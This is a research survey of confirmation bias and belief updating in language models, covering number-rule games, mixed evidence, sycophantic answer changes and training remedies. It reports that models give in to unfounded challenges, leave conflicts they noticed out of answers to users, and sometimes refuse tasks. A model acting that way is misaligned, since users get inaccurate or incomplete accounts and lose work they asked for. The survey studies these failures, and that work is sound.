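The two sets of results are compatible, because a model may drift towards its first impression when it has only its own reasoning, then abandon that impression too quickly when it receives data. No study has yet measured both tendencies in the same models.

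### Tests that can't reveal a mistake

Overreacting to results doesn't help if the results can't show that a belief is wrong. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 with a game. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to learn whether those fitted too.

Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "even numbers" when it is really "increasing numbers". The player tries 4-6-8 and 2-6-10 and hears "yes" both times. Both rules predict these answers, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the odds shouldn't change. No number of similar tests would reveal the mistake, but trying 1-3-5 would, because the guess predicts "no" and the answer is "yes".

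Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 announced the correct rule on their first try, and 21 found it eventually. The 6 had tried 1.79 triples that didn't fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for the others before their first announcement.

A triple that fits the guess can sometimes expose a mistake. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "even numbers", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a "no". Triples that fit the guess can't expose the mistake when the hidden rule covers everything the guess covers and more. The player doesn't know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to try both triples that fit the guess and triples that don't. A low ratio is a sign of a poor strategy, but it doesn't prove that the player wants to protect the guess.

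Choosing uninformative tests is a different fault from the drift that the Martingale Score measures. A Bayesian who ran only such tests would learn very little, but still couldn't predict the direction of the next update. These tests leave a wrong belief uncorrected, but the belief grows stronger only if the reasoner also weighs the evidence badly, for instance by treating each "yes" as support for "even numbers" over "increasing numbers".

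### How language models played the game

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models 80 games each. Every game started with three numbers (a triple) that fitted four possible rules, some much broader than others. For example, 89-67-2 fits "all primes", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "non-increasing". In each of 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule and then proposed a new triple. They told it whether the triple fitted the rule, but never whether its guess was right. A game counted as a success if any of the guesses was correct.

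The study tested eight models in eleven configurations, since three Qwen3 models ran both with and without a chain of thought. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In all eleven configurations, the models proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that broke it. In one published example, the rule was "all even" and the starting triple was 12, −36, −36. The model guessed that the last two numbers had to be equal, tried 2-4-4 and then 4-6-6, and kept its guess after receiving "yes" both times.

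Models that tried more triples that didn't fit their own guess tended to find more rules, but this can't be the main reason some models did better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of non-fitting to fitting triples fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. Reasoning seems to have helped these models draw better conclusions from a narrower set of tests.

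### Prompts and training that broadened the tests

The researchers tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the player to pick a feature of the example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. The dual-goal instruction labels triples that fit the rule DAX and those that don't MED, and tells the player to find a rule for each. The table shows the share of rules found by the models that reasoned before answering. In brackets is the ratio of triples that didn't fit the model's guess to triples that did.

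| Model | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

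Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the gain as a rise in the share of rules found from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the average of these six rows, with the two new prompts combined. Across all eleven rows, the average rose from about 32% to 39%. Models that answered without reasoning gained about 6 percentage points when prompted to think in opposites and lost about 6 when given the dual goal.

The researchers changed only the instructions, so the gains among reasoning models are good evidence that the prompts work. It's less certain that they work by reducing confirmation bias. Telling QwQ-32B to think in opposites raised the share of rules it found by 9 points but hardly changed its ratio. That prompt also explains that a feature is probably irrelevant if its opposite still fits the rule, and this advice on interpreting results may have helped by itself.

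The researchers then trained models to behave this way without the special prompt. They collected 72,000 test turns from games in which a model was told to think in opposites, and trained a model to produce the same turns in response to the ordinary prompt. On new rules, Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64% after training on its own turns, and Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 59% after training on the larger model's turns. Much of the smaller model's gain came from copying a stronger player, because it reached 44% when trained on turns the larger model produced with the ordinary prompt.

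Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether training on number rules carried over to a task from research on children's causal reasoning. In this task, some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine, and the player has to work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs at least one, exactly one or all of them. Qwen3-32B solved 57% of these games before the training and 77% afterwards, when it also tried more combinations that went against its guess. Without that training, the model solved 86% when instructed to think in opposites on this task. The evidence that the training transfers comes only from Qwen3-32B, because the trained versions of Qwen3-8B improved by just 2 to 6 points and none of those gains was statistically significant.

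### Newer models gathering evidence

Stronger models may collect more evidence before committing to an answer. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) compares two Qwen models on visual puzzles with unreliable clues. Qwen3.5-122B collected more evidence than the older, smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which was more confident when it was wrong (93%) than when it was right (89%).

Even recent models struggle to choose good experiments, though. The models that Akke and colleagues tested mentioned exploring new options in their reasoning 92% of the time, but they chose experiments close to ones they had already seen. An extra sentence telling them to consider every candidate and reduce their uncertainty had no effect. Removing the list of past results from the prompt, and letting the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool, made them choose less familiar experiments but didn't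 reliably lead them to better ones.

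## Why mixed evidence leaves a position standing

An unbiased reasoner can drop a view after hearing only objections, yet keep it when a few supporting points come with them. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a share is worth buying (odds of 9 to 1), and each argument shifts the odds by a factor of 2. Five arguments against buying divide the odds by 32, so the analyst is then only 22% sure and switches to recommending a sale. Two arguments for buying and three against have the net effect of one argument against, which lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1. The analyst is still 82% sure and keeps recommending the share.

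The table shows where analysts with different starting views end up if they weigh every argument in the same way.

| Starting view | 0 for, 5 against | 1 for, 4 against | 2 for, 3 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 53% | 82% |
| 75% | 9% | 27% | 60% |
| 60% | 4% | 16% | 43% |

On a forced-choice test, the analyst in the top row would look stubborn and the one in the bottom row open-minded. Lee and colleagues found the same difference between models with strong preferences for certain stocks and models with weak ones. Their design also favoured low flip rates, because the test in which counterarguments outnumbered supporting ones used only companies from the group each model preferred most.

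If opposing arguments leave a model 22% sure that it should buy, it might still answer "buy" about a fifth of the time, so flip rates near 100% require stronger arguments. If each argument shifted the odds by a factor of 4, a model that started 90% sure would fall to about 3% after four opposing arguments, but only to 69% after two supporting and three opposing ones. The link between strong preferences and low flip rates therefore doesn't by itself show bias.

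### Whether a view of the company should count

The calculation takes the 90% for granted, but a figure that high is hard to justify for a stock. Most of a model's information about Microsoft is public, so the share price already reflects it. Shares rise more often than they fall over long periods, which supports a mild lean towards buying, but nothing close to 90% for a particular company. The models also didn't have the current price. Where developers disclosed a date, the training data ended between June 2024 and January 2025. If the news in the prompt had been real, it should have counted for more than the model's general impression of the company.

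But the news was invented, and the prompt gave no source for it. Someone who distrusted all the claims equally would keep their starting view, which should have been only a mild lean.

What a reader knows about a company can reasonably affect how believable a claim about it seems. Someone who knows that Microsoft sells cloud computing will find news of a new cloud service plausible. Finding the news plausible because it favours buying, however, would be confirmation bias. The models may therefore have started from an unreasonable position but responded reasonably to the arguments.

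### Results that a strong prior doesn't explain

In the simple calculation, only the difference between the two sides matters, so one opposing argument should have the same effect as two opposing arguments and one supporting one. The order of the arguments and a reminder of who gave the first answer should have no effect.

The factual questions tested by Xie and colleagues probably break the rule about equal differences. GPT-4 kept its answer on PopQA 50.3% of the time when shown one passage supporting it and two opposing it. If only the difference between the number of supporting and opposing passages mattered, GPT-4 would also have kept about half its answers after a single opposing passage. But Xie and colleagues describe the models as highly receptive to a single coherent passage. They also report that adding a supporting passage to the opposing one raised the memorization ratio especially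 for GPT-4, which reached 65.4%. That increase would hardly have stood out if it had started from about 50%.

ChatGPT seems to have followed the share of passages on each side instead. On StrategyQA, it kept its answer 27% of the time when a third of the passages supported it, about half the time when half did, and 73% when two thirds did. For a model that follows shares, one opposing passage would be as decisive as five, because in both cases all the text opposes its answer. The first supporting passage would then make a large difference. PaLM 2 was an exception on PopQA, where its ratio was 15.8% with two opposing passages, with or without a supporting one.

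Adding equal evidence to both sides raised the ratio for most models on PopQA, though better-written passages for correct answers may explain part of the rise. Longer prompts probably didn't contribute, because when Xie and colleagues added irrelevant passages to one supporting and one opposing passage, ChatGPT gave its original answer 46.7% of the time with one irrelevant passage and 45.6% with three.

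The effect of passage order is harder to explain by a strong prior. Llama2-7B strongly favoured the last passage on PopQA. Trust in search rankings wouldn't explain this, because search engines put better results first. The model's preference almost disappeared on StrategyQA, where it kept its answer 84.0% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 86.2% when it came second.

Models depart most clearly from Bayesian updating when they favor an answer because it is presented as their own. Seeing an earlier answer about a city's latitude made Gemma more likely to keep it only when the researchers presented that answer as Gemma's own. *Kernels of selfhood* (2025) describes a similar effect on opinions. After GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, its stated attitude shifted toward the essay's position, and shifted much further when the prompt gave it the illusion of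 choosing which essay to write. The one-sided text in the conversation could explain some of the shift, but not the extra effect of apparent choice.

### Doubts about the source

Contradictory passages can also make a sensible reader trust their source less. This could explain why one supporting and two opposing passages together have less effect than one opposing passage alone, even if the model has no bias toward evidence that supports its position.

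Suppose a reader is 80% sure of an answer and gets every passage from one website. The reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the site is reliable, meaning each passage is right 95% of the time. Otherwise the site is worthless, and each passage is right half the time.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident in an answer and checks it against a site. The reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the site is reliable, with each passage right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is worthless, with each passage right half the time. A single opposing passage has a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 if the reader's answer is right, and 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 if it is wrong. The reader's confidence therefore falls to 39%, which is enough to switch. If the site instead has one supporting passage and two opposing ones, the probabilities are 0.027 and 0.061, and the reader's confidence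 falls only to 64%. A reliable site would seldom contradict itself, so the reader now thinks there is a 74% chance that the site is worthless, and gives little weight to anything on it.

The next table compares this reader with one who thinks each passage has an independent 86% chance of being right.

| Passages | Independent passages | One site of doubtful reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 1 against | 39% | 39% |
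| 0 for, 2 against | 10% | 21% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 39% | 64% |
| 2 for, 3 against | 39% | 76% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 80% | 80% |

The doubtful reader reproduces the main pattern while following Bayes' rule exactly. This explanation fits the stock experiment, where all the arguments were presented together, in similar prose and without named sources. It doesn't explain why a model would be more likely to keep its answer with two passages on each side than with one, since this reader would be 80% confident in both cases.

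No one has directly tested whether contradictions make models treat the source as less reliable. If they do, models should often express uncertainty when the evidence conflicts. ChatGPT did so in about a third of StrategyQA trials with evenly split evidence, but models rarely did on PopQA.

### When conflicting evidence should strengthen a view

In the website example, balanced evidence leaves the reader's confidence unchanged, but sometimes such evidence should raise confidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows this with a medical example. A patient has one of four diseases, which belong to two invented classes. Y1 and Y2 are "hypozedic", and L1 and L2 are "allozedic". Before any tests, a doctor gives Y1 a probability of 40%, Y2 25%, L1 5% and L2 30%, so a hypozedic disease is 65% likely. Each test has a 70% chance of indicating the correct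 disease and a 10% chance of indicating each of the others.

One test indicates L1, an allozedic disease, and another indicates Y1, a hypozedic one. They can't both be right, and Y1 was eight times as likely as L1 before the tests, so the doctor concludes that the L1 result is probably the mistake. The two results also make L2 and Y2 much less likely. The doctor's probability of a hypozedic disease therefore rises from 65% to 82%. A colleague with the opposite expectations would become equally sure of an allozedic disease from the same results. If both tests were repeated with the same results, the first doctor's probability would rise to 88%. If the two tests had indicated L2 and Y2 instead, it would have fallen to 50%.

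Jern and colleagues worked out when two people can rationally revise their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. If the evidence depends only on which hypothesis is true, people who agree about how it arises must revise their beliefs in the same direction. They can diverge if the evidence also depends on something else that they disagree about. For example, two people might glance at a chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. If one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, they will draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

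The same reasoning could explain the capital punishment experiment. Suppose a student is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree. The student also thinks that, when the experts are wrong, biased research makes a study equally likely to find either result. Two conflicting studies are then more likely if the experts are wrong than if they are right, so seeing them raises the student's confidence to 88%. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students in 1979 thought this way, only that the published results can't rule it out.

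To test whether people follow this logic, the researchers gave 417 online participants versions of the medical problem. Among participants who also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain when the calculation called for it, compared with 22% when the evidence should have made no difference. Similarly, 63% became less certain when they should have, compared with 39% when the evidence should have made no difference. Many people gave the wrong response, but they were more likely to change their certainty in a given direction when the calculation called for it.

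This reasoning could apply to a buy-or-sell decision, because "buy" covers many futures, much as a class covers several diseases. It can't explain why the memorization ratio rose when Xie and colleagues added a passage to each side, because that ratio compares two specific answers, and the doctor's odds on Y1 against L1 stay at 8 to 1 throughout. It can't explain order effects either, since the calculation gives the same result in any order. Jern and colleagues note that methods that only approximate Bayesian reasoning often produce order effects.

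### Reminders and tie-breaking

A supporting passage might help a model keep its answer just by reminding it of that answer. This would explain why, in the test by Xie and colleagues, a bare statement of ChatGPT's original answer worked as well as a full passage in its favour. But both answers were always among the options in the question, so ChatGPT saw its original answer even when every passage opposed it. A reminder must therefore need to be in the evidence itself to have much effect, perhaps because the model interprets the instructions as telling it to choose an answer found there.

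Merely mentioning an answer strongly affects some small models. In the Pythia family of open models, Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating a false capital twice instead of once raised the rate of false answers to between 85% and 97% at every model size, even though the repetition added no evidence. Changing the statement to say that the city was not the capital lowered the rate by 42 percentage points for the largest model but had little effect on the smallest. The smallest model seems to have been influenced more by the mention of the city than by what the sentence said about it.

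Fouilhé and colleagues also tested whether related text that didn't state the answer could help the models recall it. They placed true statements about other countries' capitals between the false statement and the question. As they added more of these, nearly all the Pythia models gave the false answer less often. The true statements may have prompted the models to recall capitals from memory, or made the false statement look out of place.

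Results are less clear for an encyclopedia entry on the country with the capital removed. According to the main text, it reduced false answers, but according to an appendix, it had no apparent influence. Text about plant cells, which should not have reminded the models of any capital, also changed the answers. It raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of false answers from 29% to 93% but lowered the rate in several other models. So a change in answers after adding related text isn't good evidence that the text worked as a reminder.

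Models in the stock experiment may also have been breaking ties. Lee and colleagues did not allow "hold" as an answer, so a model that judged neither side stronger had to choose on some other basis. It could choose "buy" every time without being at all confident that the share would rise. DeepSeek-V3's low entropy on balanced prompts shows that its choice was predictable, not that it was confident about the company.

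Strict tie-breaking can't explain why models kept recommending a share when most arguments were against it. The models might have treated two arguments for buying and three against as close enough to a tie, especially since the arguments were not equally convincing. If so, many of the recommendations to buy should become "hold" when the prompt allows that answer.

### Evidence from inside the models

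Researchers have looked inside models to find what determines whether they give a remembered answer or one from the prompt. Much of this work concerns attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes earlier research that found some heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the one in the prompt. Adjusting the strength of these heads made models follow the prompt more often.

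Other components, called MLP layers, process each position in the text separately and seem to store many facts. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that in models that read images, attention favours the image's content while the MLP layers reinforce what the model learned in training. A small group of attention heads in the upper layers determines which source the model follows.

Fouilhé and colleagues found similar timing in text models. They converted each layer's activity into a provisional answer, and the remembered and false capitals became clearly separated only in the second half of the network.

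These findings suggest how a model could behave roughly like a Bayesian without deliberately weighing evidence. A model's final score for each answer is roughly a sum of contributions from many components, and the difference between two answers' scores equals the log odds of one over the other. If memory contributes a fixed amount and each argument adds or subtracts its own amount, the result is the curve that Park and colleagues fitted to the stock recommendations.

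The attention heads' contributions may not be fixed, though. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work by Li and others in which heads switched between promoting the model's memory and promoting the prompt when the conflict between the two changed slightly. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of contradictory facts learned in training, cautions that a full explanation would also have to include the MLP layers.

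None of this work shows why supporting text helps a model keep its answer, because the experiments used a single source that conflicted with the model's memory. Researchers could add a supporting passage and measure which components respond. If the passage works as a reminder, the components that promote the remembered answer should become more active. If the model takes the answer from the passage instead, the change should come mainly from the attention heads that carry information from the prompt.

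### Resistance to mixed evidence and overreaction to advice

Models that resist mixed evidence also seem to overreact to opposing advice. In the latitude experiment, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants when an adviser disagreed and Gemma could not see its own first answer.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments measure different things. In the stock experiment, a model counts as stubborn if it doesn't follow the majority of the arguments. In the latitude experiment, it counts as oversensitive if its confidence falls too far. The analyst who starts at 90% should end at 82% after two arguments for and three against. If the analyst gives every argument twice its proper weight on the log-odds scale, so that each shifts the odds by a factor of 4 instead of 2, the result is 69%. The analyst has then overreacted but still makes the same recommendation.

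But Gemma overreacted almost entirely to opposing arguments. If the analyst correctly gave each supporting argument a factor of 2 but gave each opposing one a factor of 4, the odds would fall to 9 × 4/64, or about 0.56 to 1. The analyst would then be only 36% sure and would switch, and would have needed to start out more than 94% sure to keep the original view. Either the models that kept their positions favored them very strongly at the start, or models give opposing arguments less extra weight when some of the evidence is supportive.

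A model's response could plausibly shrink when the evidence is mixed. A model that weighs each side by its share of the advice would give great weight to a lone dissenting adviser, who supplies all the advice in the prompt, and respond less to a mixture. The user may also seem to expect a particular answer when the text is one-sided, as could have happened with the arguments on political questions, but not when the evidence is mixed. Doubts about a shared source would also weaken the response to a mixture. A model that responded in any of these ways would give in too easily to a lone objection and look stubborn when the evidence was mixed.

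Separately, seeing its own earlier answer makes a model more resistant to changing it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats the visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. This might be sensible for someone who has forgotten their reasons, but Gemma still had the knowledge behind its answer. This effect can occur alongside the overreaction to opposition, which is why GPT-4o could keep a visible answer when nobody objected and abandon it when an adviser did.

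### Whether mixed evidence makes models more certain

None of these experiments convincingly shows entrenchment in the strong sense, where evidence predictably pushes a view further in the direction it already leaned. A single rise in confidence isn't enough to show this. In the medical example, the doctor's confidence rose from 65% to 82% after one pair of results but would have fallen to 50% after another pair, and the doctor couldn't have predicted the direction beforehand.

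Jern and colleagues contrast this with "inevitable belief reinforcement", in which a person's belief shifts in the same direction whatever the evidence. Bayesian reasoning rules out this pattern. Their example is a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red after every spin, whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst argues that differences in background beliefs like those Jern and colleagues describe can't make predictable polarisation rational under standard Bayesian assumptions. Dorst thinks such polarisation can be rational, but has to reject some of those assumptions to defend this view. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst gives ideological sorting as a case where people's beliefs often change predictably.

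The closest match to this in language models is the drift that He and colleagues found during step-by-step reasoning, but those models received no new evidence. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-7B moved further towards their assigned beliefs after a debate, but their instructions had also changed. In the stock experiment, mixed evidence made DeepSeek-V3 less certain.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had models debate each other, which can reveal overconfidence even when nobody knows the right answer. Only one side can win, so two models that are both highly confident of winning can't both be well calibrated. But a model's confidence that it will win can differ from its belief in the position it argues, so even a steady rise in that confidence wouldn't show that mixed evidence had strengthened an initial preference.

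### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The latitude experiment would need only a few changes to test these explanations against each other. The model would hear from up to four advisers on each side instead of a single adviser, in every combination and in random order. The researchers would tell the model how accurate each adviser was, and that the advisers had learned from different data and made independent mistakes. They would hide the model's first answer from it and measure its confidence from token probabilities. The model would also answer each question with no advice and with neutral text of the same length as the advice.

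If the model starts at 80% confidence and every adviser is 70% accurate, one opposing adviser should lower its confidence to 63%. One agreeing and two opposing advisers should also lower it to 63%. If two advisers agree and two oppose, its confidence should stay at 80%.

The table shows how the model's confidence in its first answer should differ under each explanation.

| Explanation | 1 for and 2 against, compared with 1 against alone | 2 on each side, compared with 1 on each side | Further test |
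|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior only | Same | Same | Confidence matches the Bayesian calculation |
| Extra weight on agreement | Higher | Higher | The effect remains with independent advisers of known accuracy |
| Doubt about a shared source | Higher | Same | The effect appears only when advisers share a source of uncertain quality |
| Reminder | Higher | About the same | A neutral mention of the answer works as well as an agreeing adviser |
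| Tie-breaking | Higher | Same | Most answers to mixed advice become "can't tell" when the prompt allows it |

Gemma usually overreacts to opposition, so one opposing adviser would move it from 80% to about 37%. If it ended at 60% after one agreeing and two opposing advisers, its response to opposition would clearly depend on what else was in the prompt. The further tests would then help to show why.

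The same experiment could detect entrenchment in the strong sense. Two equally accurate advisers on each side provide no net evidence, so across many questions they shouldn't change the model's confidence in its first answer. If confidence were consistently higher than with neutral text of the same length, the mixed advice itself would have strengthened the model's view.

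## Ways to make models revise when they should

It is easy to make a language model change its answers more often, but it will then also change more right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and a user argues for the other option every time. If the model switches 20% of the time regardless of who is right, it keeps 60 right answers and corrects 5 mistakes, ending with 65 right. If a prompt doubles the switching rate, the model corrects 10 mistakes but keeps only 45 right answers, ending with 55 right.

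A test that used only the 25 wrong answers would make that prompt look like an improvement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separately counts regressive changes, from right to wrong, and progressive changes, from wrong to right. A useful remedy increases progressive changes relative to regressive ones, rather than raising or lowering both together.

### Prompts

The simplest remedy is to ask the model "could you be wrong?" after it answers. Hills (2025) tried this on ChatGPT-4o in *Could you be wrong*, using three kinds of question. In one, ChatGPT had to label each word in a list "Sara" or "John", and it gave Sara the words about home and John the words about careers. When asked the follow-up question, it attributed the pairing to gender stereotypes. Another asked which of four descriptions of people was linked to a higher rate of a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers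 had invented as a test. ChatGPT picked one even though "I don't know" was an option. When asked the follow-up, it said the disease appeared to be fictional.

The third question was about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily or are less satisfied when they have many options. ChatGPT described a famous jam experiment but left out the evidence against the effect, including an analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of virtually zero. When asked whether it could be wrong, it mentioned failed replications and publication bias. So asking a model whether it could be wrong can bring out counter-evidence that it has in memory but didn't use.

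Hills ran each example more than ten times and reports qualitatively consistent results, with similar results from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But Hills measured neither accuracy nor flip rates, and every first answer was flawed. A model could reasonably say "Yes, I could be wrong" about almost any answer, including a right one. The idea comes from research on people. In the experiment Hills describes, the benefit came from combining a person's first judgment with a second one made after considering possible errors. A model might also do better to use both answers than to replace the first.

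A more pointed question can make a model much less accurate. When Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to Llama 3.1 70B's answers to trivia questions, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the effect of such a challenge depends on how much the model may write before answering again. Even a challenge that contains no information can help a model correct itself if it has room to reason. Prompts that ask for counterexamples also helped models find hidden rules in a number game, but the models received a truthful answer to every test they proposed.

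Warning a model about its bias has unpredictable effects. Park and colleagues told models what earlier tests had found about their lean towards buying or selling shares, and asked them to weigh both sides evenly. They scored the models' decisions on balanced evidence from 1 (always buying) to −1 (always selling). Qwen3-8B's score fell only from 0.575 to 0.492. Llama 4 Scout's went from 0.623 to −0.546, so it leaned towards selling almost as strongly as it had towards buying. DeepSeek-R1-14B's rose from 0.095 to 0.673. A different prompt, which cast the model as an analyst with no prior preference, reduced the lean in those three models but raised Mistral Small's score from about zero to 0.497.

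In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B for biases other than confirmation bias, which their benchmark does not cover. Debiasing prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option listed, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on tests of judgment, such as whether an irrelevant number affects an estimate.

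### The layout of the conversation

A developer can also hide the model's earlier answer when asking it to reconsider. This removes the extra confidence the model gets from seeing that answer, which was 21 percentage points for Gemma in the latitude experiment. But seeing the answer also partly offsets the model's overreaction to opposing advice, so hiding it makes the model overreact more. Hiding the answer should therefore help when the objection comes from a source more accurate than the model, and do harm when the source is less accurate.

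Hiding a model's first answer and having it answer again from scratch adds some errors. The new answer may differ by chance, as GPT-4o's did in about a third of trials without any advice. The model also loses any useful reasoning in the first answer, and a user who refers to "your second point" will get a confused reply.

Attributing a model's earlier answer to another model leaves the reasoning visible. In Gemma, this removed the effect of seeing the answer, so the overreaction to advice would presumably remain. Attributing the answer to the user would be riskier, because a sycophantic model might defend it to please the user.

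A third option is to start a new conversation and show the model the two answers side by side. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models abandoned fewer right answers in a comparison than after a formal reply with the same reasoning, but they also corrected fewer mistakes. At the measured rates, the model that starts with 75 right answers out of 100 would have about 66 after comparisons and 58 after replies.

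Ignoring every challenge would have kept all 75 correct answers. This works well here partly because the user objects to every answer, whereas real users probably object more often to wrong ones. How much a model should yield therefore depends on how often the people who challenge it are right. A developer may be able to estimate this, but the model usually can't.

### Telling the user about the conflict

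A model can also report that its sources disagree. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, argue that a model should report the conflict whenever a document contradicts what it learned in training, whichever side it then takes. In the stock experiment, a model that recommended buying Halliburton left the predicted 5% fall out of its explanation. If it had mentioned the fall, the user could have disagreed with the recommendation for a good reason.

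Luo and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with questions on psychology, economics and health. They kept the 86 of 150 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a document presenting a plausible wrong answer as fact.

On multiple-choice questions based on these documents, the models usually gave the document's answer. In this test and two older collections of conflicting passages, only about a third of responses told the user about the conflict. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user. Claude mentioned it more often in the explanation than in its reasoning.

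Models that mentioned the conflict with the document were much more likely to keep the right answer. That doesn't show that telling a model to mention conflicts would make it more accurate, because an implausible document makes a model more likely both to mention the conflict and to keep its answer. Gemini and Qwen also sometimes mentioned the conflict but still gave the document's answer.

The researchers also had the models use the documents in realistic tasks, such as writing an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and it corrected the false claim more often than any other model, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. As the documents became more plausible, and their errors harder for users to notice, the share of responses that mentioned a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter.

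Disclosure can help whether the model or the document is right. But the study had no documents that correctly contradicted a model's mistake, so it can't show how often models would flag them. Models did occasionally report a conflict with a correct document, though some of those documents may have contained other errors. The study also used no special instructions, so it doesn't show how much a prompt would help.

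### Training on good and bad persuasion

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models both to resist wrong arguments and to accept right ones. They had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to argue logically, appeal to emotion, accept persuasion or resist it. Each reply led to further replies, forming a tree of possible conversations.

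The score of a reply y is

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over the replies that follow it

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if not. A reply that gives the right answer and leads to two more right answers scores 3. One that gives a wrong answer and leads to a single right answer scores 1. The researchers paired replies from the same point in a conversation and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score. They called this persuasion-balanced training because half the pairs rewarded resisting and half rewarded accepting.

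They also trained versions on only one kind of pair. The table shows how often each version ended with the right answer on separate dialogues, half pushing the model towards a wrong answer and half towards a right one.

| Model and training | Started right | Started wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral 7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
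| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Most of the benefit came from better resistance. The balanced 70B model kept 26 points more of its right answers and accepted 7 points more corrections, while Mistral accepted 6 points fewer corrections. The balance matters because the resist-only 70B model rejected nearly all corrections. It also didn't keep more right answers than the untrained model, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer.

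After balanced training, asking "Are you sure?" no longer lowered the 70B model's accuracy, which was 73.2% before the question and 73.4% after. In a separate test, the model adopted false claims from a persistent user 22.7% of the time, down from 60.8%. The resist-only version did better on that test, at 15.1%, so a developer who tested only for misinformation would have chosen the worse model.

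The training also helped models work together. When the untrained 70B and 8B models discussed a question, the one that spoke first was also the first to read the other's answer and be influenced by it. The pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model went first. Giving the stronger model balanced training largely removed this difference and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

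To find out what made a trained model switch answers, the researchers tried to predict its decisions from several measurements. These included how confident each side sounded but not how good its argument was. The probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one were enough to predict its decisions with 96% accuracy, so the model mostly chose whichever answer it already assigned a higher probability. This works for trivia, where a model can often identify the right answer after failing to produce it. It might work badly when a correction is true but surprising, for example because something changed after the model's training.

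### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Another approach is to train a model to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. After five rounds, a good assistant should have worked out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

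Suppose the user picks a $100 flight with two stops over a $750 direct one. The user probably wants a low price, but might instead like long flights. The Bayesian program starts with 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely, and after each choice it raises the probability of those that fit. Its early recommendations are often wrong because it still has little evidence.

The researchers trained three small models on the program's recommendations. For comparison, they trained other copies on recommendations that were always correct. The table shows accuracy on new flights after one round and after five. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

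| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
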